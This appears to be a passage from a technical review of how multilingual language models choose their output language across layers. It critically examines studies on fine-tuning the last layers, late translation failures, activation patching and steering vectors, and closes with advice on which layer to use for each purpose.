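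The "mixed" prompts in the table had English instructions and a question in another language, and required the model to reason and answer in the language of the question. Language consistency is the share of responses mainly in that language. Each cell gives the percentage before and after fine-tuning.

| Test and prompt | Qwen, language | Qwen, task score | Bloom, language | Bloom, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
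| MMLU, mixed | 8.4 → 99.6 | 60.5 → 74.4 | 29.5 → 98.7 | 22.3 → 21.1 |
| MGSM, mixed | 6.8 → 98.6 | 57.0 → 84.6 | 18.4 → 99.6 | 0.4 → 2.0 |
| XQuAD, mixed | 11.0 → 100 | 52.7 → 53.5 | 71.2 → 99.8 | 6.6 → 21.0 |
| MGSM, one language | 65.6 → 99.2 | 66.6 → 86.8 | 34.0 → 100 | 0.7 → 3.6 |
| XQuAD, one language | 81.1 → 99.8 | 55.5 → 55.9 | 98.3 → 99.9 | 4.2 → 20.8 |

The paper's headline result, a rise in language consistency from below 20% to over 98%, applies to Qwen's mixed prompts and to Bloom's mixed maths problems. With the other prompts, the models' consistency started higher. Qwen's task scores stayed level or rose on average, although its score on Hindi XQuAD questions fell from 29.5 to 17.1. Bloom's task scores were already so low that they could not fall much.

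The gains in Qwen's maths score are too large to come from better language control alone. The last two layers are unlikely to have learned new mathematics, but fine-tuning on worked examples could have taught the model to finish its reasoning and give an answer in the expected form.

As a control, the researchers fine-tuned randomly chosen layers instead, and both models then answered almost nothing correctly. Some of these failures may have come from unstable training, which would weaken the control as evidence for choosing the last layers. Such a complete collapse is suspicious because fine-tuning all the layers on the same data improved Qwen's scores. The training also seems to have been unstable in general. After four passes through the data, Qwen's accuracy was 70.2% with the last three layers trained, 4.8% with the last four and 73.9% with the last five.

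The middle layers in *LinguaMap* were frozen during fine-tuning and come before the trained ones, so they must produce the same states as before for the same text. Their high similarity between languages therefore could not have changed, though the paper also reports that it persisted and presents this as evidence that the repair didn't disturb them.

Because the earlier layers were frozen, all the information that the last two layers use to write in the right language must already be in the state they receive. Qwen's earlier layers therefore preserved information about the question's language, even when the original model answered in English. Training the last layers corrected the error, but this doesn't prove that those layers caused it. An earlier layer might have produced a weak signal, which the last layers learned to amplify.

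Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *CoCo-CoLa*, separated language from content with a ratio:

$$\text{CoCo-CoLa ratio} = \frac{C_{\text{input}}}{C_{\text{input}} + C_{\text{English}}}$$

$C_{\text{input}}$ is the number of correct answers in the language of the question, and $C_{\text{English}}$ is the number in English. Both include only questions whose answer differs between the two languages, which excludes most names. A model that answers French questions correctly 30 times in French and 10 times in English has a ratio of 75%, however many wrong answers it gives.

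The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of four models to answer factual questions, training each copy in one language. Averaged over six languages other than English, the copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained in English answered 56% of questions correctly in one language or the other, with a ratio of 11%. The copies trained in the language of the test answered 52% correctly, with a ratio of 90%. Training in English therefore taught the model the task in all six languages, but it answered mostly in English. Before fine-tuning, the model's ratio was 54%, so training in English made an existing tendency much worse.

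Rahmati and colleagues then fine-tuned some layers of the English-trained copies in the target language. Training the later layers gave a higher ratio than training the earlier ones in every model, often with accuracy close to that of full training. A balanced set of only 200 questions per language raised the average ratio to between 78% and 87%, depending on the model.

These "final layers" are the last 6 of 16 layers in the smallest model and about half of the layers in Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the earlier and later parts of the model have different roles, but it can't show that language control is in the last two or three layers. The experiments on Qwen and Bloom come closer to showing that.

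### When the concept is right but the word is wrong

A model can also find the right content and then fail to express it in the target language. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that this failure explains a large share of poor output in languages with little training text. Wang and colleagues had reached a similar view from the factual errors they corrected with a linear shortcut.

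Bafna and colleagues asked Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to translate 400 common words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, which gave 108 language pairs. They used the logit lens to read the last ten layers. For words of more than one token, they let the model generate its usual output and recorded each layer's top token at every step.

They counted an intermediate answer as correct if the text from any layer before the last matched a translation of the word in any of their 36 languages except the source language. The final answer had to match a translation in the target language. They then calculated the share of failures due to late translation:

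$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{correct at an intermediate layer} - \text{correct at the end}}{\text{wrong at the end}}$$

If a model has the right concept for 300 of the 400 words but translates only 140 correctly, 260 answers are wrong. The calculation attributes 160 of them, or 62%, to late translation and the other 100 to a failure to find the concept.

| Source language | Aya-23-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
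|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 17.5% | 52.1% |
| Average | 49.6% | 59.4% |

Late translation accounted for more than half of the failures in 65% of the language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. Its share of failures was highest for target languages that the models handle poorly, reaching 91% for Llama's translations from Spanish into Marathi. Aya's figure for Telugu was low because the model found the right concept for only about a quarter of the Telugu words and so had little to translate.

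These shares are probably too high, because the test is easier to pass at an intermediate layer than at the end. An intermediate answer can match in any of up to nine layers and 35 languages, while the final answer has one chance in one language. The list of accepted words is also short for the languages where the models did worst, with 2.3 translations per word in Marathi and 1.1 in Nepali, compared with about 13 in Russian. A correct Marathi synonym missing from the list would count as a failure of late translation.

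Copying a word could also be mistaken for representing its meaning. For example, "animal" is the same word in Spanish and English, so a layer that only copied the Spanish word would appear to represent the concept in English.

Even where the failure is real, it may come from a limited vocabulary rather than a fault in how the last layers work. If the Marathi word for "cliff" was rare in a model's training data, the model cannot write it, however early or gradually it switches languages. In a smaller test on four language pairs, Llama-3.1-70B found about as many concepts as the 8-billion-parameter model but wrote more correct translations, which would make sense if the larger model had learned more words. Some of the failures must also be language confusion, since the correct word in English counts as a wrong final answer.

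### Errors that begin in the middle layers

In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) found a different source of wrong answers. They used multiple-choice questions about texts, stories and everyday situations, and kept those that a model got right in English. They then compared the questions it also got right in another language with those it got wrong there.

Their measures test whether a model matches a text with its translation. For example, a question might be a story with two possible endings, given in English and Hindi. In one measure, the question counts as aligned if the hidden state for each English version is closer to the one for its Hindi translation than to the one for the Hindi version with the other ending. They measured this at the layer with the highest overall alignment, which was in the middle of the model.

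In 30 of 33 comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B, questions that the model got right in the other language were more often aligned than those it got wrong. Only eight of the differences were statistically significant. The comparisons are also not fully independent, because they apply three measures to the same 11 combinations of language and test.

Stronger evidence comes from an intervention by Ravisankar and colleagues on 148 questions that Llama had answered correctly in English but not in Italian. They ran each question in both languages and copied the English hidden state into the Italian run, at one layer and one position near the end of the prompt. Copying it at layer 14 of 32 corrected 68.9% of the Italian answers.

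To test whether the English state corrected errors only by supplying the letter of the right answer, the researchers copied states from unrelated English questions with the same answer letter. At layer 14, 41.2% of the Italian errors disappeared only when the state came from the matching question. By that depth, the English run therefore contained something specific to the question that the Italian run lacked.

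Ravisankar and colleagues take this as evidence that misalignment with English causes the errors. But the model may have understood the Italian text less well, and the poor alignment may be a symptom of that. They chose questions that the model got right in English, so the English state would have contained useful information about the answer. Copying a state from a successful Spanish run would be a good way to test the two explanations. If it worked as well as copying the English state, the errors would come from poor understanding of the question rather than from misalignment with English.

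This result doesn't contradict the translation barrier, because the two studies used tasks that expose different weaknesses. In the multiple-choice tests, the model reads a long text in Italian but answers with a letter such as A or B. It never has to produce an Italian word, so a failure to switch vocabulary could hardly appear. In the translation task, the model reads one word and an English instruction, then has to write in a language it may barely know. Aya's results for Telugu show that reading can be the main problem in translation too.

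The two stages also overlap. Bafna and colleagues found that how often Aya's intermediate layers contained the right concept depended on the target language. For Spanish words, the rate was 32.9 percentage points higher when the target was English than when it was Amharic. The rates should have been about the same if the intermediate layers found the concept without regard to the target language.

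### Late switches and abrupt switches

The experiments on neurons and fine-tuning show that changes near the end of a model can determine the language of its output. When the switch to the target language fails there, the user gets the wrong language, and in some models this happens in most responses. These studies compared successful switches with failed ones, so they did not test whether models would do better if they changed language gradually instead of suddenly in the last layers.

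But some of their results show that a late switch to the target language can be very reliable. In Llama3-8B, the steep late rise in target-language words occurred in the correct responses but not in the confused ones. After *LinguaMap*'s fine-tuning, target-language words in Qwen increased only in the late layers, yet the model wrote in the right language in nearly every response.

Late language divergence doesn't look harmful in these results either. In the original Bloom, the similarity between English prompts and their translations fell sharply after layer 24, to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi, the two lowest values that *LinguaMap* mentions. Yet apart from English, Bloom kept to the language of its exam questions most often in Hindi (97%) and Arabic (86%), compared with 50% in Spanish and 17% in French. These results cover only one model and five languages, and the different scripts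 may explain both patterns. But the results are the opposite of what one would expect if sharp divergence caused language confusion.

Bafna and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. For each language pair, they found the layer where the share of target-language words among the correct answers rose most. The position of this layer did not correlate with final accuracy, but it was always one of the last few layers, so it varied too little for a correlation to be easy to detect. The position of a switch also doesn't show how steep it is.

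A proper test would compare models that differ in how abruptly they switch to the target language and in as little else as possible. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on the same multilingual text, rewarding some copies for making target-language words readable earlier and more gradually, and then compare how often each copy wrote in the wrong language or chose the wrong word. Shibata and colleagues' penalty could not replace this training, because it limits how far the hidden state turns but doesn't control how gradually the decoded words change language.

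## Where to read and steer a multilingual model

Steering changes a model's output language without retraining, by adding a vector to the hidden states at one layer during generation. If the output changes language, the later layers must be responding to the language signal at that layer. The best layers for steering mostly come before the layers where languages differ most.

### How a steering vector works

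The simplest method is called difference in means, or DiffMean. To steer from English to French, a researcher runs many texts in both languages through the model and averages the hidden states after layer $\ell$ for each language. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to a chosen length $\alpha$, is the steering vector:

$$\Delta_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{French}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{English}}, \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\,\frac{\Delta_\ell}{\lVert \Delta_\ell \rVert}$$

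The texts need not be translations of each other. If the two collections cover similar topics, differences in content largely average out.

A steering vector computed at one layer can fail at another. Suppose that in a middle layer the average French state is (6, 1) and the average English state is (6, −1), so the vector from English to French is (0, 2). The last layer then rotates every state 90 degrees counterclockwise, which moves the French average to (−1, 6) and the English average to (1, 6). Adding (0, 2) to the English average before the last layer gives (6, 1), which the last layer maps to the French average. Adding it after the last layer gives (1, 8), which is no closer to French, because the averages now differ only in the first coordinate and the vector changes only the second.

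A large jump does not always cause this failure. If the last layer instead added 100 in a third coordinate, every state would turn by more than 86 degrees, but the difference between the languages would stay the same. The test is therefore the cosine between $\Delta_{\ell-1}$ and $\Delta_\ell$, not the cosine between the states.

### Eight methods in 32 languages

In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of steering with two kinds of prompt. They translated 70 open questions, such as a request to explain quantum computing, into 32 languages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B then answered each version in each of the 32 languages, which makes 2,240 answers per target language.

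They measured the share of answers in the target language, $F$, with an automatic language identifier. A second model, Qwen-3-8B, graded each answer's relevance, $R$, regardless of its language. The overall score is the harmonic mean, $2FR/(F+R)$, which is low if either $F$ or $R$ is low.

| Method | Llama score | Llama layer | Aya score | Aya layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 84.5 | 20 | 83.1 | 4 |
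| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 | several | 84.2 | several |
| Instruction in English ("Respond in German") | 67.7 | – | 90.2 | – |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 | – | 88.9 | – |
| Direction from a trained probe | 48.6 | 20 | 15.0 | 4 |
| DiffMean on sparse features | 42.3 | 25 | – | – |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | 23.6 | 16 | 11.1 | 12 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 15.1 | 4 | 7.1 | 12 |

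DiffMean had the best averages on Llama, but prompts and the neuron method did better on Aya, although Gurgurov and colleagues say that DiffMean consistently beats all the other methods. The comparison also favours steering, because the researchers tuned the layer or strength of each steering method but tried only one wording of each kind of prompt.

Even on Llama, at least one of the prompts beat DiffMean in six languages: Georgian, Kazakh, Maltese, Slovak, Swahili and Tibetan. Llama answered in Maltese 95% of the time when told to in English, but only 9% of the time when steered with DiffMean. The prompted answers were often poor, but the model can write some Maltese, so the vector must be failing to trigger it.

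When prompted to "Respond in English", Llama did so only 3.7% of the time, slightly more than the share of questions that were already in English (one in 32, or about 3.1%). Aya followed the same instruction 89% of the time.

Probes identify languages almost perfectly in Llama's later layers, but the model may not use the direction they find. LDA, for example, finds a separating direction by dividing the difference between the languages' averages by the variance within each language. Suppose the averages differ by 3 in one coordinate and by 1 in another, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.1. LDA weights the coordinates by 3/9 and 1/0.01, or about 0.33 and 100, so its direction lies almost entirely along the second. At a steering strength of 5, DiffMean, which uses the difference between averages directly, moves the first coordinate by about 4.7, while LDA moves it by less than 0.02. If the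 output language depends on the first coordinate, only DiffMean will change it.

PCA subtracts the target language's average before finding the directions in which states vary most, so it discards the difference that DiffMean relies on.

When a steering method works only partly, the output can mix languages. In one example, Llama was asked in Spanish about dealing with stress and steered towards German. With the probe's direction, it kept writing in Spanish but used "Methodos" and "und". It gave a full answer in German when steered with DiffMean.

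### Languages separate late, but steering works earlier

In Llama, the cosine similarity between different languages' vectors falls steadily with depth and is lowest in layers 22 to 32. Neurons that respond mainly to one language become much more common from layer 16 and cluster in layers 24 to 28. Yet steering with DiffMean worked best at around layer 20, and a steering strength of only 1 in the early layers gave scores above 80. Aya's languages also separate late, but DiffMean worked best at layer 4.

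Steering results from Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that early layers carry language-specific information, contrary to the team's inference that these layers hold language-agnostic features. If the average states of two languages differ at layer 4 in a direction that can change the output language, that layer carries a usable language signal, however small.

The arithmetic of the last layer helps to explain why very late steering is less effective. If $v$ is the steering vector, scaled to length 1, adding $\alpha v$ to the last hidden state changes the score of token $t$ to

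$$z_t = \frac{u_t \cdot (g \odot h_L) + \alpha\, u_t \cdot (g \odot v)}{r}$$

where $u_t$ is the token's row in the unembedding, $g$ holds the gains of the final normalisation, $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry and $r$ is the root mean square of the steered state. The second term in the numerator does not depend on the text. Apart from the division by $r$, steering at this point simply gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed bonus.

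Suppose "cat" scores 8, "le" 6 and "chat" 4. Adding 5 to the score of every French word raises "le" to 11 and "chat" to 9, so the model writes "le" even where the context requires the noun. Steering in a middle layer lets the later layers combine the language signal with the content and raise "chat" in particular.

### How often the language changes, and at what cost

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (*LangFIR*, 2026) built steering vectors from text in the target language alone. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They ran 100 sentences in that language through the model and kept the features that were active in nearly all of them. They then discarded any feature also active on sequences of random tokens, since these respond to things like punctuation. The steering vector was the weighted sum of the remaining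 features, usually fewer than five per language.

Removing two of these features from Llama 3.1 8B made the model worse at predicting text in the features' own language, but hardly affected other languages. The damage was generally greatest in the later layers, perhaps partly because fewer layers remain to compensate. Removing English features did almost no damage at most layers, perhaps because the signal for English is spread over many general features.

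Steering, however, worked best in the middle layers. Accuracy in reaching the target language was highest in the early-to-middle layers, translation quality rose in the middle-to-late layers, and both declined in the very last ones. Wong and colleagues chose layers 40% to 70% of the way through the models for their method, but they had not considered any layers before the 40% point when tuning.

The main test asked a model to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming it, so only the vector could specify the language. The prompts used for the table, by contrast, named the language. The table gives averages over 12 languages and three datasets, and its BLEU scores cover only outputs in the right language.

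| Model | Method | Right language (%) | BLEU when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Prompt | 82.4 | 26.9 |
| | DiffMean | 53.5 | 28.1 |
| | LangFIR | 62.2 | 23.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Prompt | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| | DiffMean | 85.3 | 27.1 |
| | LangFIR | 72.2 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 95.2 | 36.6 |
| | DiffMean | 74.2 | 29.8 |
| | LangFIR | 67.7 | 35.3 |

In the two larger models, DiffMean changed the language more often than LangFIR but produced worse translations. The BLEU averages can mislead, because a method with few successes is scored on only a few sentences. On one dataset, Llama with LangFIR has a BLEU of 100 for Portuguese, based on a single success in 100 attempts. But the same trade-off appears on FLORES+, where both methods usually succeeded with Llama. DiffMean reached the right language 91.5% of the time with a BLEU of 21.4, while LangFIR did so 76.5% of the time with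 a BLEU of 27.9.

LangFIR also failed completely for some languages, which its averages don't show. On the Tatoeba dataset, steering Llama towards Czech, Turkish, Chinese or Dutch never produced the right language. For Vietnamese, the scores were identical with and without steering. The settings for that dataset required a feature to be active in every sentence and kept only the strongest feature, so perhaps no feature qualified for some languages.

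LDA did about as well as DiffMean on Llama in these tests, although it had failed badly in *CLaS-Bench*. The ranking of methods depends on details such as the prompts, the training data for each direction and the layers tried. The right steering strength also varies between models. For LangFIR and DiffMean, Wong and colleagues chose strengths between 2.5 and 10 for Llama but between 1,000 and 10,000 for Gemma, presumably because Gemma's hidden states have much larger norms.

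In a second test, the models read an English passage and had to answer a question about it in another language. Prompting averaged an F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) of 10.8, lower than the 13.2 with no instruction about language. The prompted models nearly always answered in English. DiffMean averaged 18.9 and LangFIR 19.4. The models had no instruction tuning, so the result is weak evidence of how well prompting works in a chat model.

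In *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025) steered the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They used linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to find a 100-dimensional space that separates 204 languages. They then averaged each language's hidden states in that space and mapped each average back to the full hidden space, which gave them one vector per language. To steer from English to Indonesian, they subtracted the English vector and added the Indonesian one.

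Steering both the prompt and the answer made the instruction-tuned model respond to English prompts in the target language 99.5% to 100% of the time in nine languages. Steering only the prompt worked 64.5% to 99% of the time. The signal then has to reach the answer through attention in later layers, so steering only the prompt could hardly work at the last layer.

They also tested the method on Marchisio and colleagues' language-confusion benchmark, using English prompts that asked for an answer in another language. Steering raised the line-level pass rate from 57.7% to 85.3%, but the separate measure for stray words barely changed, from 79.5% to 80.6%.

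Lopo and colleagues' human ratings don't generally support their claim that the method preserves meaning. Native speakers rated 30 samples for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers steered from English to Indonesian averaged 2.77, better than the 1.83 the model got when prompted in Indonesian, but well below its 3.93 for English answers to English prompts. Answers steered into Thai averaged 1.10, even though the automatic identifier recognised 99% to 100% of such answers as Thai. When one Indonesian prompt asked for an email to a lawyer about a red-light ticket, the steered model replied in English about a "tug of war" between two candidates.

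Their automatic quality scores are less reliable. The main text gives a BLEU of 15.97 for steered Turkish answers, but none of the three steering methods scores above 9.65 in the appendix.

Steering can also harm answers that need no correction. When Lopo and colleagues steered the base model's answers to prompts already in the target language, a combined pass rate for lines and words fell from 64.8% to 40.4% as the strength rose from 0.1 to 1. The rate was 60.1% at 0.6, the best strength for switching languages this way. A practical system would therefore have to limit steering to cases where the model is about to use the wrong language.

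Vectors computed in the base model worked as well in the instruction-tuned model as that model's own vectors, with combined pass rates of 81.5% and 81.0%. This suggests that instruction tuning changed the language directions little at the middle layer. The researchers did not test whether the same holds in the last layers.

### Changing the content and keeping the language

Researchers can also change what a model writes about. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2025) copied hidden states between word-translation prompts, a method called activation patching. One prompt might ask for "lemon" in Italian and another for "book" in Chinese. When they copied the state from the end of the first prompt into the second run at some layers, the model produced the Italian word for "book". When they copied it at later layers, the model produced the Italian word for "lemon".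 The state therefore contained the output language at an earlier layer than the concept.

Qian and Scherrer's patching experiment gave a different order, with the specific target language taking effect after the content. The order may depend on the model and the prompt, so neither result establishes a general depth for choosing the language.

Dumas and colleagues also averaged a concept's states over several input languages and patched in the average. The model translated the concept at least as well as before. This result is easier to explain if the states share a content vector and differ by a language vector, because averaging keeps the first and largely cancels the second. If each language had its own unrelated code for "lemon", averaging should have blurred the concept.

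Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found signs that the content shared across languages favours English. They built topic vectors from sentences containing a given word, such as "animal", and used them to try to make four large models write about that topic in English, Dutch, French, German or Mandarin. They added a second vector to encourage the model to write in the chosen language. They counted a trial as successful if the output was coherent and contained the target word. Topic vectors built from English sentences generally worked better than those built from sentences in the output language.

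Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose content words in a space close to English. If the concept space were universal, they argue, vectors from every language should work equally well. This doesn't quite follow, because the models have seen far more English, so English sentences may give a less noisy estimate of the same direction. Averaging the topic vectors from Dutch, French, German and Mandarin would be a good control. If the average worked as well as the English vector, noise would be the better explanation. Schut and colleagues also cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which English vectors did only as well as those from the output language, or slightly better.

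Another of their experiments fits the shared-content view. They mixed the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch in different proportions:

$$\alpha\,h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{English}}$$

On that view, every mixture contains the full content vector, and only the language part changes. Accuracy on such facts generally stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, while the language of the answer changed. The models leaned towards answering in English.

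Both groups find that content and language are partly separable in the middle of the model, and both find a bias towards English. They disagree about whether this bias means the concepts themselves are English.

### Which layer to use for embeddings and classifiers

The last layer is a common default for tasks that need a vector and no generated text, such as search or classification, but it is often not the best choice. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks and found that an intermediate layer usually beat the last one.

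The best layer depends on the model's training objective. Lopo and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-0.5B with LaBSE, an encoder trained to give translations similar vectors. They used linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers to identify the language of sentences in FLORES-200. A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns a sentence the most common language among the stored sentences closest to it.

| Model and layer | Cosine between translations | Language F1, linear classifier | Language F1, nearest neighbours |
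|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first | 0.59 | 94.2 | 83.7 |
| Qwen, middle | 0.92 | 91.8 | 55.3 |
| Qwen, last | 0.37 | 92.5 | 71.7 |
| LaBSE, first | 0.63 | 95.1 | 88.4 |
| LaBSE, middle | 0.76 | 94.2 | 78.9 |
| LaBSE, last | 0.75 | 70.9 | 3.9 |

Translations are closest to each other in Qwen's middle layer, but they remain close in LaBSE's last layer, where its training objective applies. Using LaBSE's middle layer just because the middle layer suits Qwen would bring back much of the language signal that LaBSE's training removed.

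The results depend as much on the classifier as on the layer. From Qwen's first layer to its middle layer, the linear classifier's score drops by only about 2 points, while the nearest-neighbour classifier's drops by 28. Multilingual search, like the nearest-neighbour classifier, relies on distances between sentences, so the middle layer is a better starting point than the last. Subtracting each language's average before comparing sentences should help further.

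High similarity between translations does not guarantee good results. Lopo and colleagues correlated this similarity with how well Qwen transferred four tasks between languages. In the middle layer, the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.53 and averaged 0.16. In the last layer, where translations are least similar, they averaged 0.28. These results mean that a similarity curve cannot replace a test on the task itself, but they don't mean that last-layer embeddings are better, since Qwen used all its layers to do the tasks.

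### Choosing a depth and checking claims about the last layer

These results support starting at different layers for different purposes in a next-token model. The exact layer still needs tuning for each model, as the gap between layer 20 in Llama and layer 4 in Aya shows.

| Purpose | Where to start | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the input language | Nearly any layer, with a linear classifier | The classifier may rely on script or punctuation |
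| Match texts across languages | Middle layers, with language averages subtracted | Similar vectors may not improve the task |
| Change the output language | Early to middle layers | Fluent-looking output with the wrong content |
| Change the topic or a fact | Middle layers | Vectors may work better from English than from other languages |
| Predict the coming token | Last layers | The state may reflect the next word more than the sentence |

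Claims about the last layer need more checks than claims about the middle layers. A researcher who finds that English and Hindi separate sharply at the last layer of a Llama model needs the usual controls before concluding that this layer determines the output language: the state before the final normalisation, unrelated sentence pairs, and a comparison with each language's average subtracted.

Those checks would show that the languages separate at that point, but not that the model selects the output language there. Steering at several depths would test this, with a separate vector for each layer, scaled in proportion to the typical length of that layer's states. Random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model. If steering at layer 12 changes the language as reliably as steering at the last layer, the late separation probably results from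 a selection made in earlier layers.

The researcher should also check whether the same answers pass on both language and content. If a model asked for Hindi writes half its answers in good English and half in meaningless Hindi, it scores 50% on each measure but has produced no good answers in Hindi. Speakers of the language should also read a sample, because a language identifier accepted nearly all the Thai answers, but readers found almost none of them natural.
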